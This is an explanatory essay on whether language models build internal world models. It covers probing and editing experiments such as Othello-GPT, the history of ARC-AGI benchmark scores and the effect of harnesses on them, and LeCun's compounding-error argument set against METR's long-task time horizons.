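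If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations so that the probe gives a different result, then check whether the model's output changes to match.

A probe may also do the work itself. Suppose the activations contain only a list of the moves in a board game. A powerful probe could learn the rules from its own training examples and work out the position from the list. Hewitt and Liang, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials. They suggest giving the same kind of probe a control task, in which each word has a random label. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the resulting measure:

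selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

If selectivity is low, the probe's success is weak evidence about the model. But selectivity can be misleading. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that identified parts of speech with about 94% accuracy and learned random labels with 74%. It therefore looked like the least selective probe in the study, although another test had suggested the opposite. One possible reason is that activations usually identify the word, so a probe can easily look up any label attached to it. Control tasks are a useful check on the probe, but researchers still need interventions to test whether the model uses the information.

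### A model that learned Othello from lists of moves

The best-known experiment uses the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line, and the trapped discs then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves. Each move was one token naming a square, such as C5. The model had no information about the rules, the board or the colours, and its only task was to predict the next token.

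Li and colleagues trained one copy of the model on about 112,000 championship games and another on 20 million games of random legal moves. They then gave each copy the start of new games and checked whether its most likely next move was legal. The copy trained on random games chose an illegal move 0.01% of the time, the championship copy 5.17%, and an untrained network 93.29%.

Memorisation can't explain this. Li and colleagues trained another copy without the games that start with C5, one of Othello's four possible opening moves. This removed about a quarter of all possible games, but the copy's error rate was still only 0.02%.

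They next tried to read the board from the activations. This is harder than reading the moves, because a disc may change colour several times and the list of moves doesn't record the changes. Probes classified each square as empty, black or white. Labelling every square empty would give an error rate of 47%. Linear probes were wrong on more than 20% of squares, not much better than the roughly 27% error rate on an untrained network. Probes with an extra layer of calculation were wrong on only 1.7% of squares at best, compared with about 26% on an untrained network.

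Finally, Li and colleagues adjusted the model's activations in each of 1,000 positions until the probe classified one square differently, for example as black instead of white. Changing a square changes which moves are legal. If the edited position had ten legal moves, for example, they took the model's ten most likely moves and counted the legal moves that were missing and the illegal ones that appeared. Measured against the edited position, the model's moves contained an average of 2.68 errors without the adjustment and 0.12 with it.

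They repeated the test with 1,000 positions that no legal game could reach, and the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This result is particularly hard to explain by recall, because no training game contains any of these positions.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) explained why linear probes had done so badly. Othello-GPT records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, rather than whether it is black or white. Black's discs are "mine" on Black's turns and "yours" on White's, so a linear probe trained to detect black discs on both players' turns gets contradictory signals. Linear probes trained to classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" were right on up to 99.6% of squares.

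Editing the board also became simpler. To turn a disc from "yours" into "mine", Nanda and colleagues added a fixed list of numbers to the activations in each layer:

new activations = old activations + α × ("mine" direction for that square)

where α sets the strength of the push. This left an average of 0.10 errors, about the same as the more complicated method. They could also erase a disc by pushing towards "empty", which left 0.02.

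Later work suggests that this isn't limited to one small network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. They report up to 99% accuracy in matching the models' internal features to the board without labelled examples.

### Maps and dates in ordinary language models

Othello-GPT has a vocabulary of 60 moves on a board of 64 squares. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for a world model in Llama 2, an ordinary language model from Meta. They gave it the names of almost 40,000 places, such as "Los Angeles" and "Caspian Sea", and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the model's internal activations. They did the same for the years historical figures died and for several other sets of places and dates.

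They measured success with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. The largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, reached 0.91 for places around the world and 0.84 for the years of death. It reached only 0.36 for places within New York City, many of which are obscure.

Gurnee and Tegmark pointed out a weakness in their own evidence. The model might record only which country a place is in, and the probe could learn each country's position from its training examples and put every city near the middle of its country. They therefore trained probes with one country left out and tested them on that country. Predictions got worse but stayed clearly better than chance. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the others, but not in the right place. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that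 the model itself represents space.

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the analysis with word vectors, a much simpler source of information. These are fixed lists of numbers that record which other words a word tends to appear near. The vector for "sharp" is the same in "a sharp pain" and "a sharp suit", and no network processes the context. Barenholtz averaged the vectors of the words in each name. He also tried vectors for Wikipedia articles, which distinguish people or places with the same name. He compared both with the smallest Llama 2 model, which has 7 billion parameters.

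| What the probe reads | R² for latitude and longitude | Median error for places | R² for year of death | Median error for year of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 and 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Vectors for Wikipedia articles | 0.79 and 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Llama 2's activations | 0.89 and 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

Word vectors can do this because people write differently about different places. The vectors for places further east tend to be closer to the vectors for British spellings such as "learnt", and those for places further west to the vectors for the names of American universities. A predictor can also get a high R² just by knowing which country each place is in. If it always guessed the average position for that country, it would score about 0.96. Llama 2 was poor at ordering places within a country, though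 better than the other two.

An earlier study, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), had raised the same doubt. According to Barenholtz, it found that three older language models predicted the coordinates of cities no better than word vectors did. Gurnee and Tegmark objected that the study covered only small models and a few hundred cities.

Barenholtz acknowledges that the comparison has limits. The Wikipedia vectors had an advantage because they came with the right article already chosen and Gurnee and Tegmark had built their datasets partly from Wikipedia. Even so, Llama 2's typical error on places was less than a third of theirs. Barenholtz also leaves out the experiments in which Gurnee and Tegmark edited individual neurons, which they regard as strong evidence that the model uses its representations of space and time. He claims only that reading a fact from a language model's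 activations can't establish that it has a world model, not that language models lack one.

His result also challenges some critics. If associations between words are enough to place a city within about 2,400 km, then they contain a rough map of the world. A critic who says that a model has learned "only associations" therefore cannot assume that it has learned nothing about where things are.

### Programs that move a robot

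*Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2023) describes the experiment closest to Bender and Koller's Java case. Jin and Rinard used Karel, a teaching language whose instructions move a robot around a small grid and make it pick up or put down markers. Their training text consisted of 500,000 random programs of six to ten instructions, each preceded by five starting grids and the five grids that the program produced from them.

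The model learned only to predict the next token of this text. After training, Jin and Rinard gave it new pairs of grids, and it wrote a correct program for 92.4% of them. While it wrote, they used probes to read the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle after each instruction. The training text never showed these intermediate states. The linear probe scored 63% and the most powerful probe 82%.

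Jin and Rinard tested whether the activations contained only a list of the instructions so far, leaving the probe to work out where the robot was. They changed what the instructions meant, for example by making "turn right" mean "turn left", and trained new probes to track the robot under the new meanings from the same activations. If the activations held only a list of instructions, the new probes should have done just as well. With left and right swapped, the linear probe's score fell from 63% to 57%, and the most powerful probe's from 82% to 81%. With a more drastic change of meanings, the scores fell to 53% and 76%.

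Jin and Rinard conclude that the model represents some of what the programs mean. Their probes tracked the real robot significantly better than an imaginary one, but the gap was small for the most powerful probe, so much of its score may reflect what the probe learned rather than what the model represents. The probes' scores rose during training along with the share of correct programs, which suggests that the two are connected. But Jin and Rinard did not edit the robot's position in the activations to see whether the next instruction changed, as Li and colleagues did with the Othello board.

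They also report signs that the model represents where the robot will be after instructions the model has not yet written, but the evidence is thin. Two instructions ahead, the best probe scored 77%, while assuming that the robot's state would not change scored 76%. One instruction ahead, that assumption did better than the probe.

Jin and Rinard's model saw inputs and outputs with every program, whereas the model in the Java case sees only code. They gave their model no special means of interpreting the inputs and outputs, so the result counts against Bender and Koller's view that a learner would need some. The result does not test the stricter case of code alone.

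In one respect, their data support Bender and Koller on that stricter case. If someone removed the grids and trained a model on random strings of Karel instructions, "turn left" and "turn right" would appear equally often and in the same contexts, so the model could not learn from the text which was which. Code that people write for a purpose has more structure, and its names and comments give further clues.

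### Good routes from a bad map

The evidence so far is mostly about whether a model records the state of something. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, asked whether a model's outputs are consistent with one coherent world. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan, worked out routes between them, and wrote the routes as directions such as "East, North". They trained models to predict the next direction.

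The models seemed to do very well. One trained on shortest routes found the shortest path between new pairs of points 97% of the time. Its next turn was almost always legal, and a linear probe could read the current intersection from its activations 91% of the time.

Vafa and colleagues show why a high rate of legal moves can be poor evidence that a model represents the world. In a game where players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000, a program that picks columns at random keeps no record of the board, yet more than 99% of its moves are legal because the columns are hardly ever full. A better test checks longer sequences of moves. For example, a model that gives directions should allow the same onward routes after any two routes that reach the same corner on the way to the same destination, and different onward routes after two that reach different corners.

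They scored the models on both tests. "Same place" below is the precision of the model's answers when two routes had reached the same point, and "different places" is the share of the true differences between two points that it detected. For the last column, the researchers replaced the model's choice at each turn, with a probability of 1%, 10% or 50%, by the legal turn to which the model gave the lowest probability, and measured the share of routes that were valid.

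| Training routes | Probe finds the intersection | Same place | Different places | Valid routes with detours (1%, 10%, 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 66%, 6%, 0% |
| Shortest paths with varied street lengths | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 64%, 4%, 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100%, 100%, 93% |

The training routes had about 38 turns on average. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about 68% of routes of that length would contain no detour. The first model produced valid routes 66% of the time, so it seems to have failed almost every time it met a detour.

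Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the street map implied by each model's routes. The maps contained streets running in impossible directions and streets that would have to pass over others. Occasional mistakes in the routes don't explain these errors, because when the researchers added mistakes to correct routes at the model's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

The impossible map shown in the paper came from the model trained on random walks, which also handled detours best. So a model can navigate well with an incoherent map, although this model's map must have been good enough for it to recover from most wrong turns. The probe results also call for caution, because a probe could find the current intersection in over 90% of cases even for models that could not get back on course.

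The two Othello models scored differently on the same measures. The model trained on random games did well and produced nearly perfect games even after researchers forced moves. The model trained on championship games failed to recognise most pairs of openings that lead to the same position, and it failed as soon as researchers forced a move.

Vafa and colleagues also tested general-purpose language models on puzzles about three people in three seats. When the clues allowed only one seating, GPT-4 always gave the right answer. But when two different sets of clues left the same possibilities open, its answers about which further clues were allowed often differed between the two sets, and it scored only 0.21 on the "same place" measure. This test is closer to ordinary chatbot use than the taxi routes are, though it covers models from 2024 and earlier.

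### Orbits without Newton

A good world model should also help with new tasks in the same world. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on simulated solar systems, each written as the positions of its sun and planets at regular intervals. The model learned to predict orbits accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it further on a small set of examples that gave the force on a planet at each point. If the model used Newton's mechanics to predict orbits, it should have needed few examples to get the forces right.

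The forces were wrong. The formula that best described them made no physical sense and changed depending on which solar systems the researchers used. They conclude that the model had learned separate rules of thumb for particular cases rather than a general law.

Some of this failure may be weaker evidence of mere pattern matching than it seems. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler predicted orbits very accurately from their shapes, without Newton's law of gravitation. A model that had learned Kepler's geometry would fail this test too, though few people would say that Kepler was only matching patterns. The simulation also left out the planets' pull on each other, so a planet's path revealed almost nothing about its mass, which the force depends on. That might explain why the forces were the wrong size, but not why the formula changed from one set of solar systems to the next.

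Vafa and colleagues applied a similar test to Othello. They gave each board position a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the model further on a few examples. A model that relies on the board position should give the same label to two lists of moves that lead to the same position. The models tended to give the same label to positions with the same legal next moves, even when the boards differed. So a model can use its record of the board to predict moves, as the editing experiments showed, and still not rely on it when it learns a new task.

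Models may fail to use available information more widely than this. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) studies models that build a representation of a situation from their prompt. It describes these representations as "otherwise-inert" and examines whether the models use them better when they write out their reasoning.

### Many small rules

Researchers can also trace the calculation that leads to an answer, as Nanda and colleagues did for part of Othello-GPT. Working out which squares are empty is easy, because every move names a square and discs are never removed. The model's attention heads, components that copy information from earlier tokens, collect the names of the squares already played. After the first set of attention heads, a probe could tell empty squares from occupied ones 98.9% of the time, up from 76.8% just before them.

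How the model tracks the discs' colours is harder to explain, and the account is incomplete. Nanda and colleagues found that the activations record which discs each move turns over, but they did not fully work out how the model updates the board. They also found that the model has another way to find legal moves besides using its representation of the board. From about halfway through the game, it often settled on the right moves in an earlier layer than the one where a probe could read the whole board. With few empty squares left, a simpler rule may be enough, such as checking whether an empty square has opposing discs around it. But the model still used its representation of the board late in the game, because editing it then changed the moves, with an average of only 0.112 errors.

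Arithmetic also seems to involve several methods at once. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin and co-workers, 2024), which introduced the term "bag of heuristics", classifies individual neurons by the numbers they are associated with. One neuron in layer 30 most strongly promotes the answers "5", "005" and "05", and the study labels it a rule for results from 4 to 6. The next answers it promotes are 948 and 891, which are unrelated to 5, so other neurons must rule them out.

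Such rules could produce the right answer to 47 + 38 if, for example, one neuron favoured answers that end in 5 and another favoured answers between 80 and 89. Neither neuron computes the sum, but only 85 fits both rules. A model that worked this way would make mistakes on sums its rules don't cover, and its wrong answers would often have the right last digit or be about the right size. A model that used the school method and sometimes failed to carry would more often be wrong by exactly 10 or 100. Researchers can compare these predictions with a model's errors. They can also switch off a neuron and check whether errors increase mainly on the sums it should help with.

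A label for one neuron explains very little of a calculation. To measure how much a set of labelled neurons explains, researchers would need to test how often the model still gets the sum right when they disable everything else, and how often it fails when they disable only that set.

Language models don't always learn narrow rules. *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) describes an experiment in which Ahuja and co-workers trained models on text where the verb always came right after its subject. A model could have learned either that a verb agrees with its subject or that it agrees with the nearest noun. The trained models preferred "The key to the cabinets is on the table" to "The key to the cabinets are on the table", so they had learned the rule about subjects. Futrell and Mahowald conclude that models have learned "the real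 thing" about grammar to a meaningful extent, but leave open whether models understand what the sentences say.

### Which version of "no world model" has failed

The strongest version of the claim is that next-token training can't give a program an internal record of a situation that shapes its output. Othello-GPT is a counterexample. It was trained only to predict the next token, and when researchers change its internal record of the board, its moves change to fit the new position. So the 2021 phrase "any model of the world" is wrong if it is meant as a general claim about what next-token training can produce.

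Critics can fairly object that Othello is an easy case because the list of moves determines everything about the board, while a news report leaves out most of what happened. In the Karel experiment, the grids likewise describe the robot's world in the text. A defender of Bender and Koller's definition could also argue that the board is just a summary of the moves and therefore still form. No probe or edit could refute that argument.

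The claim that ordinary language models have no world model is harder to settle. Place names alone are weak evidence against it, because Barenholtz recovered so much from word vectors. Tests have produced evidence against the opposite claim, that models predict text well because they have a coherent model of the world. Models that found almost every shortest route failed after one wrong turn, and GPT-4 contradicted itself about how three people were seated in three seats.

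The results best fit a third view, that language models have partial and inconsistent world models. The papers that started the dispute did not predict this. The 2021 paper denied that language models have any model of the world. Li and colleagues, and Gurnee and Tegmark, presented a choice between a collection of surface statistics and a representation of the process behind the text. A mixture of the two is easy to accept afterwards because it is compatible with almost any result.

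Bender and Koller came closest to making a prediction with their octopus thought experiment. The octopus chats well about familiar subjects but is useless in an emergency, much as the taxi model gives good directions until there is a detour. But they expected a text-only learner to fail however much text it had. The model trained on random walks also learned only from strings of directions, yet it recovered from nearly all its detours.

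One explanation is that random walks include streets no sensible driver would take, so a model trained on them has to learn what happens after a bad turn. The same would be true of random Othello games. The models trained on random data also had much more of it, which might matter more than the variety, but the taxi results give some reason to doubt this. The model trained on shortest paths with varied street lengths had about 14 times as much text as the one trained on plain shortest paths, and was no better with detours.

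A fair comparison would be to train two identical models on 20 million Othello games each, one on random games and the other on games between strong computer players. If the variety of the training games is what matters, the second model should be much worse at recognising when two openings lead to the same position. If it does about as well as the first, that explanation is wrong.

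## Benchmark scores over time

Outsiders can't examine the activations of the best commercial models, but they can give each new model the same kind of test and compare the scores. If a critic predicts that models will never pass a certain score, a later model can prove the critic wrong. The ARC-AGI tests are the most useful for this, because the AI researcher François Chollet designed them to separate memorised skill from the ability to solve new kinds of problems.

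### Puzzles that nobody has practised

Chollet published the first version of ARC in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. The same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In an easy task, the rule might be to fill hollow grey shapes with yellow. People need about 30 seconds per task on average, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Every task has its own rule, and the foundation, which Chollet co-founded, bases its official scores on unpublished tasks.

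In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet explained why language models had scored so badly on the ARC-AGI test. In his view, a model stores millions of small programs learned from human writing, and it responds to a prompt by fetching and running the one that fits. This can produce any level of skill on familiar tasks, but the model can't put together a new program for an unfamiliar one. Making models bigger should therefore help very little, and scores rose only from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. The winner of a 2020 competition had reached about 20% with a program that tried combinations of handwritten operations.

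### OpenAI's o3

Chollet wrote that post in December 2024 because OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had just scored 75.7% on 100 unpublished tasks. With 172 times as much computing power, it scored 87.5%. He called the result "a genuine breakthrough" and accepted that o3 could adapt to unfamiliar tasks.

He suggested that o3 searches through many possible chains of thought for one that solves the task, which lets it assemble the new program that earlier models could not. He said this was speculation, but two months earlier ARC Prize's blog had already published a post on beating the test by combining neural networks with a search for programs.

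Since o3 is still a language model, its results in December 2024 disproved the claim that language models cannot adapt to new tasks. The narrower claim that they cannot do so without reasoning first still holds. According to the foundation's 2026 paper, the latest models still do poorly on the first version if they answer without reasoning. A high score without reasoning would disprove this claim and would be easy to observe, so the claim is more than an excuse.

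The December post also said that early trials suggested o3 would score under 30% on the next version, even with a lot of computing power, while a smart person would score over 95%. The o3 that OpenAI later released, a different version from the one Chollet had tested, scored 3.0% in May 2025.

Training and cost both make the o3 scores hard to interpret. OpenAI had trained the model on 75% of the public training tasks, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. ARC Prize later estimated that o3 cost about $26 per task at 75.7% and $4,560 at 87.5%, whereas people solved the tasks for about $5 each. Cost doesn't affect whether a model can solve a puzzle, but the two scores are hard to compare because the higher one took 172 times as much computing.

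### The second and third versions

ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025. It kept the coloured grids but used tasks that combine several rules and take people about 300 seconds on average. ARC-AGI-3 followed a year later and is more like a set of video games. The player isn't told the rules or the goal, and sees a 64 by 64 grid, presses one of a few keys or clicks on a cell, and sees what changes.

In ARC-AGI-3, a model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people who finished the same level:

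level score = (human actions / model actions)²

A model that needs twice as many actions gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. So the best score at release, 0.50%, doesn't mean that a model finished one game in 200.

The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games. Ten people tried each candidate game, and it was eligible for the test if at least two of them finished it. Every game is therefore solvable, but an ordinary player would fail some and score below 100%.

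| Test | Date | System | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% | No reasoning training |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% | No reasoning training |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | o3, early version | 75.7% | About $26 a task |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | o3, early version | 87.5% | About $4,560 a task |
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | o3, released version | 3.0% | Reasoning model |
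| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2025 | Competition winner | 24% | $0.20 a task |
| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | Reasoning model |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Standard harness |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Standard harness |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard harness |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter harness |

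TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported on 18 November that a newer OpenAI model was the first to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3. The gain would be 0.1 percentage points if the model used the Provider Adapter, or 37 points if it used the Standard harness.

Scores on other tests have risen too, but their questions have changed. In early 2025, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 3,000 expert-level questions from many academic fields. They later cut it to 2,500, so early and recent scores are not from quite the same exam.

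FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems. In July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the original 50 problems. Epoch AI then found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and issued a corrected set in June 2026, with 43 problems in Tier 4. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had errors, and the 2025 model had answered all of those correctly but been marked wrong, its true score would have been at most about 47%, so the corrections can't explain most of the rise.

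### One model, two scores

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness carries forward only the notes Astra writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories.

The adapter mattered more than how hard the model reasoned. With it, Astra scored 96.7% even at a reasoning effort of "none", 34 points above its best score with the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the most widely repeated comparison, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, used scores from different harnesses. TNW had published that comparison itself.

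The harness doesn't explain everything, though. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and condensing the history tripled Sol's score. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang et al., 2026) gives Sol's official scores as 7.78% on the unpublished games and 13.33% on the easier public ones. Tripling the higher score gives only 40%, so Astra must also play much better than Sol.

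Some harnesses supply more than memory. Zeng and colleagues' harness has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens, and plan with it. They report about 99% on the public games with Anthropic's models, a figure ARC Prize has not verified. ARC Prize built as much human knowledge as it could into a harness, which scored 95.3% on the public games, according to *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. A harness can help in some games but not others. With one from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on one game and stayed at 0.0% on another.

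If a harness contains strategies for the games, some of the credit belongs to the people who wrote them. The Provider Adapter only helps the model remember, and a person playing a game also remembers what she was thinking a minute ago. The 99.9% figure seems fairer for judging what the whole system can do, while the 62.7% figure is better for comparing different companies' models.

However, the foundation had promised in its paper to report official scores without a special harness. It defined beating the test as matching human efficiency on unpublished games seen for the first time. Astra did that only with the adapter. In September, the foundation decided to report both scores for future models.

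Astra's runs over 55 games cost about $26,000 with the Standard harness and $19,000 with the adapter. That is about $475 and $340 per game, compared with about $13 for a person's attempt.

### Practising for the test

The foundation believes that developers have trained models towards the first two versions, whether or not they meant to. A developer can ask a model to invent and solve puzzles in the same style, then discard the wrong solutions and train on the rest. After millions of these practice puzzles, almost every puzzle in the official test will resemble one of them.

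ARC Prize gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think grids of digits without mentioning the test or any colours, yet the model's chain of thought called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours the test uses. This is good evidence that Gemini's training included ARC puzzles, but it doesn't show how much this raised its score. To measure that, a tester could keep the rules but replace the square cells with hexagons and the digits with unfamiliar symbols. A model that relied on having trained on ARC puzzles should then lose far more points than people do. When Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4 sums in base nine instead of base ten, its score probably fell far more than people's would have.

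The paper also states that no previously learned heuristics help with the first version. If practice on similar puzzles raises scores, that claim can't be quite right, and some of the low scores before 2024 came from unfamiliarity with the format, not only from an inability to handle new problems.

ARC-AGI-3 is harder to practice for because the foundation published only 25 games and kept 110 private, and most of the private ones work differently from the public ones. A developer could still train a model on thousands of games it made itself. A new set of games in another format, made after Astra's training ended, would show how far its skill carries over.

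### What a rising score rules out

Before launching ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize expected models to need many more actions than people, even in games the models finished. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize reported along with the scores that its hypothesis had been wrong.

Inferring a mechanism from a score is much harder. On the first version, a blind search through handwritten operations scored about 20%, and by December 2024 a combination of cheap competition programs scored 81%, more than o3 did in its cheaper run. These systems worked in very different ways, so someone who thinks that models only match patterns can accept all the scores in the table and say that the patterns are more general than critics used to think.

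Resource limits can rule out some mechanisms, as they did with Block's table of conversations. ARC-AGI-3 penalises every wasted action, and its designers aimed for games in which random play would beat a level at most once in 10,000 tries. A score near 100% therefore rules out blind trial and error.

Astra's notes are a better clue to what it does instead. It recorded objects, positions and rules in its own shorthand, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", and ARC Prize describes these notes as symbolic world models. With the Standard harness, the notes are all that the model carries forward. A tester could check whether Astra relies on them by changing them, as Li and colleagues did with Othello-GPT's board. If the tester changed the recorded position of a wall and Astra began to steer around the wrong place, the notes would be guiding its play. If Astra played as before, it might be making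 little use of them.

### A new test or a new criterion?

*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, describes each version as a response to weaknesses that progress on the previous one had exposed. Work on each new version began early, which weakens the objection that the test was made harder only because models had started to do well on it. Chollet wrote in a 2024 post that ARC-AGI-2 had been in development since 2022, long before o3, and that work on a third version had already started. ARC Prize released a preview of ARC-AGI-3 in July 2025, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explained in January 2026 that it would test exploration, planning and memory. At that time, the best competition entry on ARC-AGI-2 had reached only 24%.

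In his 2024 post, Chollet wrote that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will have arrived when "creating tasks that are easy for regular humans but hard for AI" becomes impossible. By AGI he means a system that can learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person. A harder version of the benchmark is consistent with this criterion, because passing any one version was never supposed to be enough.

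However, the tasks that count as "easy" for people have become harder. People need about 30 seconds for a task in ARC-AGI-1 and 300 seconds for one in ARC-AGI-2. In ARC-AGI-3, a typical successful attempt at a game took about eight minutes, and a game could qualify even if eight of the ten people who tried it failed. ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and AI systems that improve themselves. Few people would find either easy, so such a test would replace Chollet's criterion.

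Chollet's criterion also has no deadline. If designers fail to find a suitable task this year, a sceptic can say that they will find one next year. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as suggesting that people may look back on Astra as the first AGI. Under Chollet's rule, a single new game that most people find easy and Astra cannot learn would count against that suggestion, but Brockman has not adopted the rule.

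A fixed procedure could commit both sides to accepting a result that went against them. Several teams would each have six months and the same budget to design 100 games, and a game would count only if at least eight out of ten people finished it within ten minutes. The best available model would then play every game that counted, using a harness agreed beforehand. If it matched people on all of them in two successive years, with new designers each time, the sceptics would accept that Chollet's criterion had been met. If it failed even a few games, and kept failing them when retested, anyone who had called it an AGI would withdraw the claim.

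## Long software and agent tasks

People finish the games in ARC-AGI-3 in minutes, but programmers now give agents work that would take a person days or months. If Yann LeCun is right that language models' mistakes pile up, the models should fail at such work.

### Errors that compound

In a slide for a Harvard lecture, LeCun (2024) assumed that each new token from an auto-regressive model, which writes one token at a time, has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, the same calculation as for independent slips in the Tower of Hanoi. With an error rate of 1%, 100 steps succeed 37% of the time and 1,000 steps about 0.004% of the time. LeCun called these models "doomed" and the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". According to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at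 NYU seminar*, he repeated the claim in September 2025.

This argument is easier to test than most because it includes a formula, which few critics offer. However, LeCun gave no value for e, and some value of e fits any single success rate. A tester therefore has to measure success at one length and use it to predict success at another, as with the puzzles.

The error rate e can also fall. In posts reproduced on the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, LeCun accepted that training can reduce it, but said this can't eliminate the problem. The length at which a model succeeds half the time is roughly 0.69/e, so halving e doubles that length. The formula therefore sets no limit on the tasks a future model could finish, and the conclusion that the models are doomed also requires that e stop falling.

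The formula assumes that errors are independent and that a model never recovers from one. Sawtell-Rickson's *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (2025) reports that LeCun called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) accepts the algebra and examines whether the assumptions hold when another program checks the model's output.

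Agents that write software usually have such programs. A compiler, which turns source code into a form the computer can run, rejects code that breaks the language's rules and reports where. Tests run the code and compare the results with the expected ones. The agent can then undo a bad change and try something else. If checks catch 99% of errors and the agent repairs them, an error rate of 1% per step falls to 0.01%, and a 1,000-step task succeeds about 90% of the time.

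If an agent can recover from mistakes, its chance of being on track need not keep falling as the task gets longer. Suppose it has a 1% chance of going off track at each step and, once off track, a 10% chance per step of getting back. In the long run it will be on track 0.10/(0.10 + 0.01), or about 91%, of the time, whether the task has a thousand steps or a million. Mistakes that no check catches still compound, as LeCun says. A better version of his argument would predict that agents can finish long tasks, but only when something catches their errors.

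### How METR measures long tasks

METR, a non-profit research group, produces the best-known measurements of how models perform on long tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced its measure, the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes in half of its attempts. Length is measured by how long the task takes a human.

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures an agent's time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and uses the average time of those who succeed as the task's length. For some tasks it has only estimates. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, which gives the agent's chance of success at each task length. The horizon is the length at which that chance is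 50%. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the agent works, since agents are usually several times faster than people.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | About 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | About 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
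| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11 to over 270 hours, depending on the scoring |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a working week, on a new set of tasks |

The figures up to Claude Opus 4.6 come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The horizon grew more than a thousandfold between GPT-3.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. LeCun's formula is consistent with this growth if e fell by a similar factor, but such growth is hard to reconcile with calling the models doomed.

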